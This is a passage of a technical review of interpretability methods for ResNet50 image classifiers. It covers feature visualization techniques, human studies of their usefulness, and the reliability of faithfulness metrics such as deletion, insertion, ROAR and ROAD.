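which settles at $w / 2\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda = 0.05$, every step removes 10% of the initial noise, so after 50 steps only 0.5% of it is left. The final picture is simply the weight vector, which is also the gradient. For a linear score, activation maximization therefore adds nothing to a signed saliency map. It can add something for ResNet50 because the gradient changes as the image does.

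### Keeping the image readable

Without a penalty, the search produces fine-grained noise with a very high activation. This is expected for ResNet50 because its gradient contains a lot of fine detail, partly from strides and pooling, and each step of the search adds more of it to the image. A norm penalty limits brightness but doesn't favour smooth images. For example, the pixel rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 have the same norm. Total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours, is 3 for the first row and 1 for the second, so penalizing it favours the smoother row. It also penalizes a zebra's stripes, even when the unit responds to them.

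Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that keep the activation high in many positions survive. In the linear case, maximizing the average score over random shifts gives the average of the shifted weight vectors, which is a blurred version of the original. Weights of 1, −1, 1, −1 cancel completely when averaged with a copy shifted by one position, while 1, 1, −1, −1 becomes 0, 1, 0, −1. Shifts therefore remove much of the checkerboard that ResNet50's strides produce. *SALVE* (2025) still uses random transformations with both penalties.

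The search can also adjust the strengths of waves that add up to the image, instead of adjusting its pixels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's 2017 recipe does this and boosts coarse waves. If a fine wave gets a tenth of the boost of a coarse one, its strength in the image changes only a hundredth as fast under plain gradient ascent, because the boost scales both the gradient and the resulting change. This Fourier parameterization can still produce every image, so the maximum stays the same. But it changes the path the search takes, which largely determines the picture because nobody runs the search to the very end.

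### Choosing what to maximize

ResNet50's logit averages over the 49 cells of the last grid, so the highest logit comes from an image with strong evidence in every cell. This is probably one reason class images often show a dozen overlapping dog faces instead of one dog. Maximizing one class's logit also doesn't hold down the others, so an image that raises the logit of one dog breed can raise another's even more. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) fed class images back into ResNet50, and the network gave the intended label to only 21.3% of those made with the Fourier recipe.

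Maximizing the probability would penalize evidence for other breeds, but the optimizer can raise the probability just by suppressing the other classes, a problem Simonyan and colleagues ran into. The search also starts slowly from noise, where the probability and its gradient are both tiny, unless one maximizes its logarithm instead. For a question about two particular breeds, the difference between their logits is a better target.

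Activation maximization inside the network can target the average of a whole feature map or its value in a single cell. Maximizing the average favours a pattern that repeats across the image, so it can make a feature look more like a texture than it is. Maximizing a single cell favours one copy of the pattern near that cell's centre. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025), a study of a smaller relative of ResNet50, measures responses to such images at the centre cell. ResNet50's feature maps come out of a ReLU, so if the starting noise leaves the chosen cell at zero, the gradient is also zero and the image never changes. Targeting the value before the ReLU avoids this.

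Feature maps are the most useful target for someone who already has a heatmap. In ResNet50, a bright cell's contribution to the logit is a sum of 2048 terms, one for each channel, and one can visualize the channels with the largest terms. Görgün and colleagues did something similar with relevance scores from another attribution method. By their own reading of the images, the three most relevant channels for "zebra" seemed to respond to stripes and fur texture, and those for "pineapple" to groups of fruit, which they consider a sign of overfitting. A heatmap could show that the pineapples were bright, but not whether having several of them helped.

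### Why deeper networks gave poor images

The older recipes work on VGG but give nearly unreadable images for deep residual networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, attribute this to excess high frequencies. They averaged the spectra of images made with the Fourier recipe for a vision transformer and found far more fine detail than in photographs. They did not see this excess with VGG. They suggest that the boost for coarse waves is too weak in very deep networks, and report that adding more random transformations doesn't help. Because they measured this on a transformer, it is only indirect evidence about ResNet50, but ResNet50's noisy gradients are consistent with the explanation.

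Their method, MACO, stops the search from adding fine detail at all. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests lie. MACO sets every magnitude $r_k$ to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases $\varphi_k$. The linear case shows what this does. If the weight vector has magnitudes $|W_k|$ and phases $\theta_k$, the score is proportional to

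$$\sum_k r_k \, |W_k| \cos(\varphi_k - \theta_k),$$

which is largest when every $\varphi_k$ equals $\theta_k$. The resulting image has the phases of the weights and the magnitudes of an average photograph. A wave to which the unit hardly responds still appears at full strength, so parts of a MACO image may have little to do with the unit. MACO therefore comes with a transparency mask, which averages the gradients from all the steps and hides the regions where they were small.

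Fel and colleagues tested whether other classifiers recognize the images. When the images were made from ResNetV2, VGG16 gave the intended label to 90% of those made with MACO and 20% of those made with the Fourier recipe. DenseNet did so for 93% and 25%. This suggests that MACO images show features that many networks share. However, an image that correctly showed a peculiarity of one network would score lower on this test. Fel and colleagues similarly warn that showing a spurious feature may require an image that departs from the natural spectrum.

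In their experiments on another transformer, FlexiViT, the average logit was 5.12 with the full method. Removing the mask, the random crops and the added noise raised it to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs of their class. The full method therefore produces an image that raises the score a lot under constraints based on people's ideas of a good picture.

### From maximizing to matching

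Görgün and colleagues largely give up maximization. Their method, VITAL, records the activations that real photographs of a class produce at several layers. It then adjusts a noise image until its activations have the same distribution in each channel as the photographs' activations. To compare the distributions, it sorts both lists of values and penalizes the differences. If a channel has the values 0, 0, 1 and 9 for the photographs and 9, 9, 9 and 9 for the artificial image, the penalty is large, which discourages repeated patterns. The values can appear anywhere in the grid, so the method doesn't copy the layout of a photograph.

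They compared four methods on ResNet50. The second column of results comes from CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text:

| Images | Right label from ResNet50 | Right label from CLIP | CLIP, among top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 29.7% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | 92.2% |

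DeepInversion is an older method that also uses statistics of the activations. ResNet50 correctly classifies all of the images DeepInversion generates from it, but CLIP correctly classifies fewer than a third, so an image that one network classifies correctly can still be hard for other networks to classify. VITAL takes about 40 seconds per class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

VITAL's images are clearly easier to recognize, but they can include features that don't affect the prediction. Suppose every photograph of a bird also contains leaves. The leaves will activate some channels, and an image that matches those activations will probably contain leaves whether or not they affect the "bird" logit. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce this risk by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, but the image then depends on an attribution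 method, which has its own problems. MACO's class images use much less information from photographs, so leaves in a MACO image would be better evidence that the network responds to leaves.

Image generators make this problem worse. They produce very realistic pictures, but Fel and colleagues argue that one can't separate what the generator contributed from what the classifier did. With any method that uses a generator, the ears in a realistic picture of a cat could come from the generator rather than the classifier. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that methods which steer a generator with text prompts lose information when they turn an image into words, and proposes EnergyDPS to avoid this loss.

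### Pictures that mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that the pictures produced by activation maximization can be changed almost at will with little effect on how the network processes photographs. One experiment added a small circuit to each output of Inception-V1, an older network. The circuit checks whether the input is a photograph or an artificial image and passes on a different unit's activation in each case. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs then yields a picture of a donut. The circuit distinguished the two kinds of input correctly 99.49% of the time, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

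For ResNet50 they used a method that needs no such check. It exploits the fact that the search pushes activations far beyond anything that photographs produce. Suppose a unit computes $x_1$, and both $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 10 for every photograph. Someone changes the unit to

$$x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 5x_2 - 60).$$

The second term is zero for every photograph, so the network behaves as before. But a search that raises $x_1$ will eventually push it past 60. The gradient is then 2 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, so the picture fills up with $x_2$, which doesn't affect the unit on any photograph. Geirhos and colleagues used this idea to give all 512 units of one ResNet50 layer nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

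This is not a concern in an unmodified ResNet50, but the fooled networks show that a picture can be disconnected from how a network handles photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore checked ordinary networks too, reasoning that an artificial cat should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They found that it largely takes a different path, and concluded that such pictures do not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion seems a little too strong. The picture still correctly shows a pattern that raises the unit's activation, although photographs may raise it with a different pattern.

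VITAL might do better in this test because it matches activations from photographs directly. The proof that no such method can be reliable for a network we know nothing about in advance is more discouraging, but we do know that ResNet50's last steps are linear.

### Do people learn anything from the pictures?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict which of two photographs would strongly activate a feature map in Inception V1. In the first experiment, the 10 participants were right 82% of the time after seeing artificial images made with the 2017 recipe, and 92% of the time after seeing real photographs that strongly activate the same feature map. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with the photographs. Without either kind of image, their accuracy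 was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed the result and showed no significant difference between experts and laypeople. When people saw only one example instead of nine, accuracy was 65% with an artificial image and 73% with a photograph.

Photographs found by a simple search through a dataset did better than the optimized images. But the test favours photographs, because the examples and the test pictures both came from the photographs that activate the feature map most strongly. If these all show birds among leaves, people can match them correctly by the leaves, even if the feature map responds only to beaks. An optimized image might have shown only the beak.

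In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how hiding a patch of a photograph, such as a dog's head, changes a unit's activation. People were right 68% of the time with images made by activation maximization and 60% without any images. Other simple ways of showing what a unit responds to helped about as much. The artificial images therefore convey some information about causes, but hardly enough to justify the extra effort over simpler methods. Better classifiers have not solved this problem. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine networks and found that the newest seemed even harder to interpret than older ones.

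Fel and colleagues repeated the hidden patch task with 174 participants and included ResNet50. Compared with seeing no images, seeing MACO images multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2 with the transparency mask and 2.5 without it. Doubling the odds would raise a success rate of 60%, for example, to 75%. The Fourier recipe didn't help significantly. These results are averages over ResNet50, VGG16 and a transformer, and the units were class outputs such as "broccoli" and "hot dog". Someone who recognizes broccoli in the picture can guess that hiding the broccoli will lower the activation, so showing people the word "broccoli" might have helped just as much.

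Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate images and describe them in their own words. VITAL got far more high ratings than the other methods, and people's descriptions of its images were closer to the true class names. This shows that people can name what they see, which is easier than predicting what the network will do. These comparisons didn't test MACO or VITAL against real photographs, so Borowski and colleagues' result remains the benchmark.

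### Giving a feature a place in the photograph

Unlike a heatmap, activation maximization is not tied to a particular photograph. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) combines the two. It collects the activations that photographs of a class produce and breaks them down into a few recurring combinations of channels, called concepts. It does this with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each list of activations as a weighted sum of concepts, with no negative weights. This suits ResNet50 because the activations in its last feature maps are never negative.

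The arithmetic is simple enough to follow in one cell with two channels. Suppose one concept is (2, 1) and appears wherever there is dog fur, and another is (0, 3) and appears wherever there is grass. A cell with activations of (4, 5) then contains two units of fur and one of grass:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix} = 2 \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

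If the class "dog" has weights of 1 and −1, the cell's value in the class activation map is $4 - 5 = -1$, and the usual ReLU turns it black. Split by concept, that value is the sum of $2 \cdot 1 = 2$ from fur and $1 \cdot (-3) = -3$ from grass. At ResNet50's last layer, one can split the whole class activation map this way into one map per concept, plus whatever the factorization leaves out. CRAFT instead ranks concepts by how much of the variation in the output each one causes, then traces them back to regions of the photograph.

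CRAFT's best known example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which ResNet50 labels "shovel". Where an ordinary heatmap gives one overlay for the whole decision, CRAFT gives separate maps for the two most influential concepts, which Fel and colleagues call "dirt" and "ski pants". They suggest these concepts matter because people in photographs of shovels often stand on dirt or wear ski trousers while clearing snow. That explanation is much more specific than a bright region over the astronaut's legs.

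People still name the concepts by looking at examples, and activation maximization may help them do so. MACO can be used to search for an image whose activations point in the same direction as a concept. Fel and colleagues made such images for concepts from all 1000 ImageNet classes, and they show each one beside the photograph crops that best fit the concept. They hope that seeing both makes people less likely to settle on the first explanation that comes to mind. For example, if every crop for "ski pants" also contains snow, the artificial image may help people tell whether the concept is about the snow.

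Concepts are more arbitrary than channels, however, because the user chooses how many there are. A different number can split "dirt" into two concepts or merge it with another. A concept's position is also uncertain, because we don't know exactly which pixels feed a cell. Even if the picture of dirt is convincing, the user has to alter the photograph to find out whether ResNet50 would still predict "shovel" without the dirt.

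## Does the prediction change when the highlighted pixels are removed?

We can test an attention map's faithfulness by altering the photograph and running ResNet50 again, for example to see whether it still predicts "shovel" without the dirt. Many published comparisons of attention maps measure localization instead, because ImageNet includes boxes around its objects but no record of what a network used. The two measures can disagree badly. If ResNet50 recognizes a bird by the leaves around it, a faithful map scores poorly against the bird's box, while a map that always highlights the bird scores well and hides the network's reliance on the leaves.

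### Scoring a map against a labelled box

The pointing game takes the brightest pixel in the map for a class and counts a hit if that pixel lies on an object of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues made the game harder by computing maps for a network's five most likely classes and letting each method reject a class whose map never became bright enough. Rejecting an absent class also counted as a hit. On GoogLeNet, Grad-CAM was right 70.58% of the time, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP, an earlier method that passes probabilities backwards through the network. GoogLeNet ends in average pooling and one linear layer, as ResNet50 does, so CAM would presumably do about as well as Grad-CAM. But the game checks only the brightest point, so a map can score a hit with 48 of its 49 cells wrong. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method that always points at the centre would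 beat a random guess.

Box tests use more of the map. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, kept the pixels above the map's average and drew the tightest box around the largest connected patch. Under the usual ImageNet rule, the box is correct if its overlap with the labelled box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Suppose a map highlights only a bird's head, a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, and the bird's box measures 100 by 100. The overlap is $1600/10000 = 0.16$ of the combined area, so the map fails, even if the network used only the head. A box around the entire image, which requires no map, fails for only 50.9% of the photographs.

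Phang and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates localization from faithfulness. They trained a second network to produce masks that keep the evidence for a ResNet50's prediction and hide the rest. The localization error was 35.7% with masks trained against one fixed ResNet50. It fell to 33.4% with masks trained against a changing pool of classifiers, because these masks were less specific to the network they were supposed to explain. The masks trained against the fixed network did better on another score, which crops the photograph to the box and checks whether the classifier still recognizes it (0.07 against 0.13, where lower is better). Phang and colleagues warn that masks from the pool may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier.

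Localization has improved more slowly than the number of new methods suggests. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) compared CAM with five later methods on ResNet50 and other networks, allowing each method the same amount of tuning, and found no major improvement over CAM.

A low score is also hard to interpret. Khadka and colleagues compared maps of a chest X-ray classifier, DenseNet-121, with boxes drawn by radiologists. The overlap was 0.263 for their own method, DD-CAM, and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. Like ResNet50, DenseNet-121 normally ends in average pooling and a single linear layer, and at that layer Grad-CAM divides up the logit exactly. The low overlap may therefore come from the coarse grid or from a network that relies on something other than what the radiologists marked, and the score can't be used to tell which.

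### Covering one region at a time

Occlusion directly measures how the prediction changes when part of an image is covered. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the class score at each position. A big drop means the covered region mattered. The method needs no gradients or other access to the inside of the network, but it runs the network once per position. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, used squares of 50 by 50 pixels in steps of 25, which gives about 64 positions. For a ResNet50 trained on retina scans, occlusion took 170 milliseconds per image, compared with 10 for Grad-CAM.

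The size of the occluding square affects the result. A square of 50 pixels can hide a small bird completely, while a smaller square may hide only its beak. Occlusion also misses evidence that appears more than once in the image, such as when there are two birds.

To test Grad-CAM against occlusion, Selvaraju and colleagues ranked the patches of 2510 photographs by how much covering them changed the score, and compared this ranking with the brightness of several maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation image raised the correlation slightly, to 0.261. A correlation of 0.25 means that one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. These figures don't come from ResNet50, where Grad-CAM and CAM would have tied.

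### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the most widely used removal scores, along with a method for making maps. The method covers a photograph with thousands of random masks, one at a time, and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the classifier gives the class when that mask is applied. To compare these maps with others, they removed pixels a few at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest, and plotted the class probability against the share of pixels removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve. If a map is good, removing its highest-ranked pixels should make the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area is better.

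Suppose the probability is 1.0 for the whole photograph, 0.4 after a third of the pixels are gone, 0.1 after two thirds and 0 at the end. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1.0+0.4}{2}+\frac{0.4+0.1}{2}+\frac{0.1+0}{2}\right)=\frac{0.70+0.25+0.05}{3}\approx 0.33.$$

Probabilities of 1.0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 for the second map give the same area as the first map's. The second map ranks more of the decisive pixels at the top, but the score doesn't reflect this.

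The insertion score instead starts from an image without content and adds the brightest pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. If both tests fill the missing pixels in the same way, inserting pixels in one order is the same as deleting them in the opposite order. Deletion tests whether the brightest pixels are necessary for the prediction, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. If an image contains two birds, a map that marks only one of them may do well on insertion and poorly on deletion.

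Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant grey but started insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. They worried that the network might mistake an oval region inserted on a constant background for a balloon.

Such details make it impossible to compare scores from different papers. Here are three sets of scores for the same method, Grad-CAM, on ResNet50 and ImageNet photographs:

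| Source | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, 2018 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Dekdegue and colleagues, 2026 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

Dekdegue and colleagues removed 1% of the pixels per step, while Guo and colleagues removed 3136 pixels per step, a sixteenth of the image. Step size alone can hardly explain the gap between 0.37 and 0.61, so the fill for removed pixels, the photographs or the trained weights probably contributed too. Comparing a new method's insertion score of 0.5 with the wrong one of these three results would make it look like a big improvement or a big failure.

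### Scores for CAM variants on ResNet50

Within one protocol, the comparison is fairer. These are the results of Dekdegue and colleagues for ResNet50 on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Confidence increased (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 30.15 | 18.23 | 61.19 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.60 | 27.25 | 20.94 | 60.08 |
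| XGrad-CAM | 22.53 | 29.15 | 18.30 | 64.48 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 32.85 | 21.13 | 64.90 |
| Group-CAM | 19.29 | 32.25 | 17.86 | 65.48 |
| Union-CAM | 16.34 | 38.00 | 21.08 | 65.69 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 42.25 | 19.26 | 67.12 |

The first two columns show how the probability of the class changes when the photograph is multiplied by the map, which blackens the photograph where the map is dark. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25%. If it rises, the drop is recorded as zero and the photograph counts toward the second column.

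Fusion-CAM, the paper's own method, is best in three columns, but plain Grad-CAM beats it on deletion. The average drop also favours bright maps. A map that is 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged, so it gets a perfect drop of zero although it explains nothing. Fusion-CAM's last step tends to brighten the map, which may explain part of its lead in the first column.

Gaps of two or three points in this table don't show that one formula is more faithful than another, because the insertion scores of Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM differ by 3.29 points even though the two methods should produce the same map at ResNet50's last layer. XGrad-CAM weights each feature map by an average of its gradient that gives more weight to cells with large activations, but at that layer the gradient is the same in all 49 cells, so any average gives the same result. The 3.29-point gap is larger than the 2.22 points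 between Score-CAM and Fusion-CAM. The two methods may have run on different layers, or their code may scale the maps differently. The table also has no random ranking of pixels for comparison, so it doesn't show how much any of the maps helps.

Khadka and colleagues report averages over ResNet50 and two other networks with the same kind of ending. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM had nearly identical average drops in confidence, 15.30% and 15.37%, but differed by 4.6 points in how often confidence increased. Khadka and colleagues also measured the opposite alteration, masking the highlighted region and keeping the rest. Confidence fell by 38.7% with DD-CAM and 38.2% with Grad-CAM, so removing the highlighted region does change the prediction, but on average these networks keep more than half of their confidence. For three VGG networks, confidence fell by 54.2% with DD-CAM and 51.2% with Grad-CAM.

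Guo and colleagues scored 15 methods on ResNet50, including methods that work in pixel space. This is a selection:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.078 | 0.368 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.088 | 0.367 |
| Saliency map | 0.115 | 0.365 |
| Score-CAM | 0.116 | 0.380 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.116 | 0.449 |
| LIME | 0.169 | 0.562 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.250 | 0.513 |
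| Occlusion | 0.285 | 0.507 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the scores of randomly altered copies of the photograph. Guo and colleagues used only ten copies, yet LIME came second of the 15 methods on insertion. Occlusion, which works only by removing regions, came last on deletion. Across all 15 methods, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.6, so a method that does well on one tends to do badly on the other. Necessity and sufficiency are different properties, but it is hard to see why a faithful map should have to do worse on one to do better on the other.

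There are also reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Two other tables in the same appendix, for different networks and different images, are identical, so at least one must be a copying error. Guo and colleagues' method is a network trained to predict explanations. They selected its training examples with the same ten scores they later used to rank it, so its first place on average is not very surprising.

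### Are the blanked images a fair test?

The main objection to all these scores is that a photograph with a grey hole is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the network has lost evidence or because the image is strange. Suppose that covering the leaves lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.9 to 0.5, and covering an equally large piece of empty sky lowers it to 0.6. Most of the 0.4 drop from covering the leaves then has nothing to do with the leaves.

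ResNet50 responds to such patches, as it did when Karjauv covered an empty spot on a spider's web. The shape of the removed area also affects the result. Removing the pixels highlighted by a pixel-space map may leave thousands of scattered dots, which add fine-grained noise to the whole photograph, while removing those highlighted by a class activation map leaves one smooth patch. Comparing the two maps this way partly measures how the classifier reacts to these different kinds of damage.

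Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the filling affects the result. They explained a breast MRI classifier with 116 test scans and filled the deleted patches in several ways. Their "black" was a value far below anything in the scans. Their classifier was a vision transformer, which can also ignore a patch completely if one masks it in the attention calculation. These are the deletion scores, where lower is better:

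| Ranking of the patches | Black | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM looks slightly worse than a random ranking with black patches but is clearly better with attention masking. Black patches apparently ruin the prediction whatever order they are applied in, so every method ends up close to random. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the order of the best two methods depends on how the removed pixels are filled, but those differences are well within the margin of error.

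They found a second pitfall in comparing maps for one class with maps that ignore the class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over class-blind methods may therefore come from targeting a specific class. The study covers one task and one classifier, which was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not hold for other networks. Attention masking can't be used on ResNet50, because a convolution needs a number at every position, and even zero represents a colour.

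### Do the scores agree with each other?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues had earlier tested the scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and used four methods to make maps for all 10,000 test images. As a fifth method, they added an edge detector, which does not use the network. They then replaced up to 100 of each image's 1024 pixels with either the average colour of the dataset or random colours.

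If a score is reliable, it should rank the methods in a similar order for most images. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Values below 0.65 commonly count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which mostly made rankings look more consistent by coming last. An average over thousands of photographs is therefore a poor guide to which map is best for the next one.

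The order of removal mattered even more. When the pixels with the highest values were removed first, gradient times input did best with average colour, and SHAP, a method based on game theory, did best with random colours. When the pixels with the lowest values were removed first, the edge detector and another method that tends to highlight edges did best. This is probably because an edge detector gives its lowest values to large areas of even colour, and painting those over with an average colour destroys little information. A map can therefore score well by giving low values to areas such as blue sky, whether or not it depends on the network.

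Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network and say they show only that such scores can be unreliable. But the negative correlation between deletion and insertion in the ResNet50 results above looks like the same problem in a bigger network.

### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, answered the objection about strange images by making them ordinary. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

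1. Compute a map for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say 50% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new ResNet50 from scratch on the damaged photographs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test photographs.

Because the new network has seen grey pixels throughout its training, a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. Photographs contain a lot of redundant information. After Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, a retrained ResNet50 still reached about 64% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 77% on intact photographs.

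This random ranking was also the baseline for the maps. Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones. SmoothGrad did no better, but VarGrad and the squared-gradient version of SmoothGrad both beat the baseline. These results are more relevant to ResNet50 than most, but they concern pixel-space maps, so they don't show how well CAM would have done.

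Besides taking computing time, ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose the original ResNet50 recognizes a bird by its beak, and a map correctly marks the beak in every photograph. ROAR retrains the network on photographs with the beak removed, so it learns to use the tail and may be just as accurate. The map then gets a poor score even though it was correct. A high score shows that the removed pixels contained information about the label that was hard to replace, but not that the original network used them. ROAR can also only score a method as a whole, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, so it can't show whether a particular map is faithful.

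Another weakness of this test is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the label. If a map follows the outline of a bird, removing its brightest pixels leaves a bird-shaped grey hole. The retrained network can identify the bird from the hole's shape, and accuracy stays high because the map was so precise. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that such leaks distort the rankings of attribution methods and contribute to the disagreement between rankings from removing the highest pixels first and those from removing the lowest first.

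Their own test, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the hole harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have a value of 60 and the diagonal ones 30, the new value is

$$4 \cdot \frac{60}{6} + 4 \cdot \frac{30}{12} = 40 + 10 = 50.$$

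When a removed pixel's neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves a system of linear equations to fill in all the values at once. It adds noise because a perfectly smooth patch would reveal which pixels were removed. ROAD doesn't need retraining, so it tests the original network, and it uses up to 99% less computing time than ROAR. With this way of filling in pixels, the rankings from the two orders of removal agreed much better.

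ROAD works best for small gaps. If half of the photograph is missing, neighbour averages fill it with a smooth blur, which is again unlike a photograph. Averaging also preserves some of the evidence it is meant to remove. A gap in the middle of green foliage becomes a green patch, so if the network responds to the colour of the leaves and not their outline, ROAD will wrongly score the leaves as unimportant. Better agreement between two orders of removal makes the test more consistent, but it can still misidentify what the network used.

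### Birds with removable parts

Researchers can remove a part from a computer-generated image without leaving a hole. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) did this in *FunnyBirds*, a set of rendered cartoon birds in 50 classes. Each class has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove the beak, the program renders the scene again without it, showing whatever was behind it. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so removing the beak doesn't create a new kind of input for the network.

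One of their tests compares two rankings of the parts. The first ranks them by how much the class score falls when each part is removed, and the second by how much importance the map gives them. Take this example:

| | Beak | Wings | Tail | Feet | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score without the part | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Importance according to the map | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The map swaps only the first two parts, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Other tests remove every part that the map ranks as unimportant and check whether the prediction stays the same, or vary background objects that have no effect on the class. Hesse and colleagues applied their tests to 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, and ResNet50 was one of the networks.

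This is the cleanest removal test so far, and it comes close to addressing the question about the bird and the leaves. Its weakness is that the network must first learn from cartoon birds. A ResNet50 trained on five interchangeable parts may combine evidence differently from one trained on ImageNet, where fur, grass and snow all carry information and nobody has a list of the parts. Passing this test therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will be reliable on photographs, although failing on such simple images makes that unlikely.

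### A limit on what attributions can reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that for some attribution methods, no test can give a general guarantee. Their results cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline. It is linear if, roughly, its attributions for a sum of separate functions are the sum of its attributions for each one. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

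A function of one input shows the idea. Let $f(x) = x$, and let $g$ rise steadily from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then fall steadily to 1 at $x = 1$. With a baseline of 0, a complete method has to give the input $x = 1$ the value

$$f(1) - f(0) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad g(1) - g(0) = 1.$$

The two explanations are identical, but a small change in $x$ moves the two outputs in opposite directions, because $f$ has a slope of 1 there and $g$ has a slope of −2. By linearity, the same is true for functions of many inputs, since one can use either $f$ or $g$ as the contribution of a single pixel without changing the attributions of the others.

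Bilodeau and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions about the model, such as whether the output would rise if a feature increased. Someone who answers by tossing a coin that lands on "yes" 70% of the time detects 70% of the true cases and correctly rejects 30% of the false ones, for a total of 100%. The theorem shows that, in the worst case, answers based only on a complete and linear attribution can't exceed that total.

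The theorem assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain functions like both $f$ and $g$, which is easily true of neural networks, and that the user knows the attribution but nothing else about the model. It also requires the guarantee to hold for every model in the family, so it doesn't rule out that integrated gradients works well on a particular trained ResNet50. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete and which do distinguish $f$ from $g$ at $x = 1$, although only for small changes. Nor does it undermine the class activation map's account of the last layer, because the function from cells to logit is known to be linear, but a function like $g$ can occur between the pixels and the cells.

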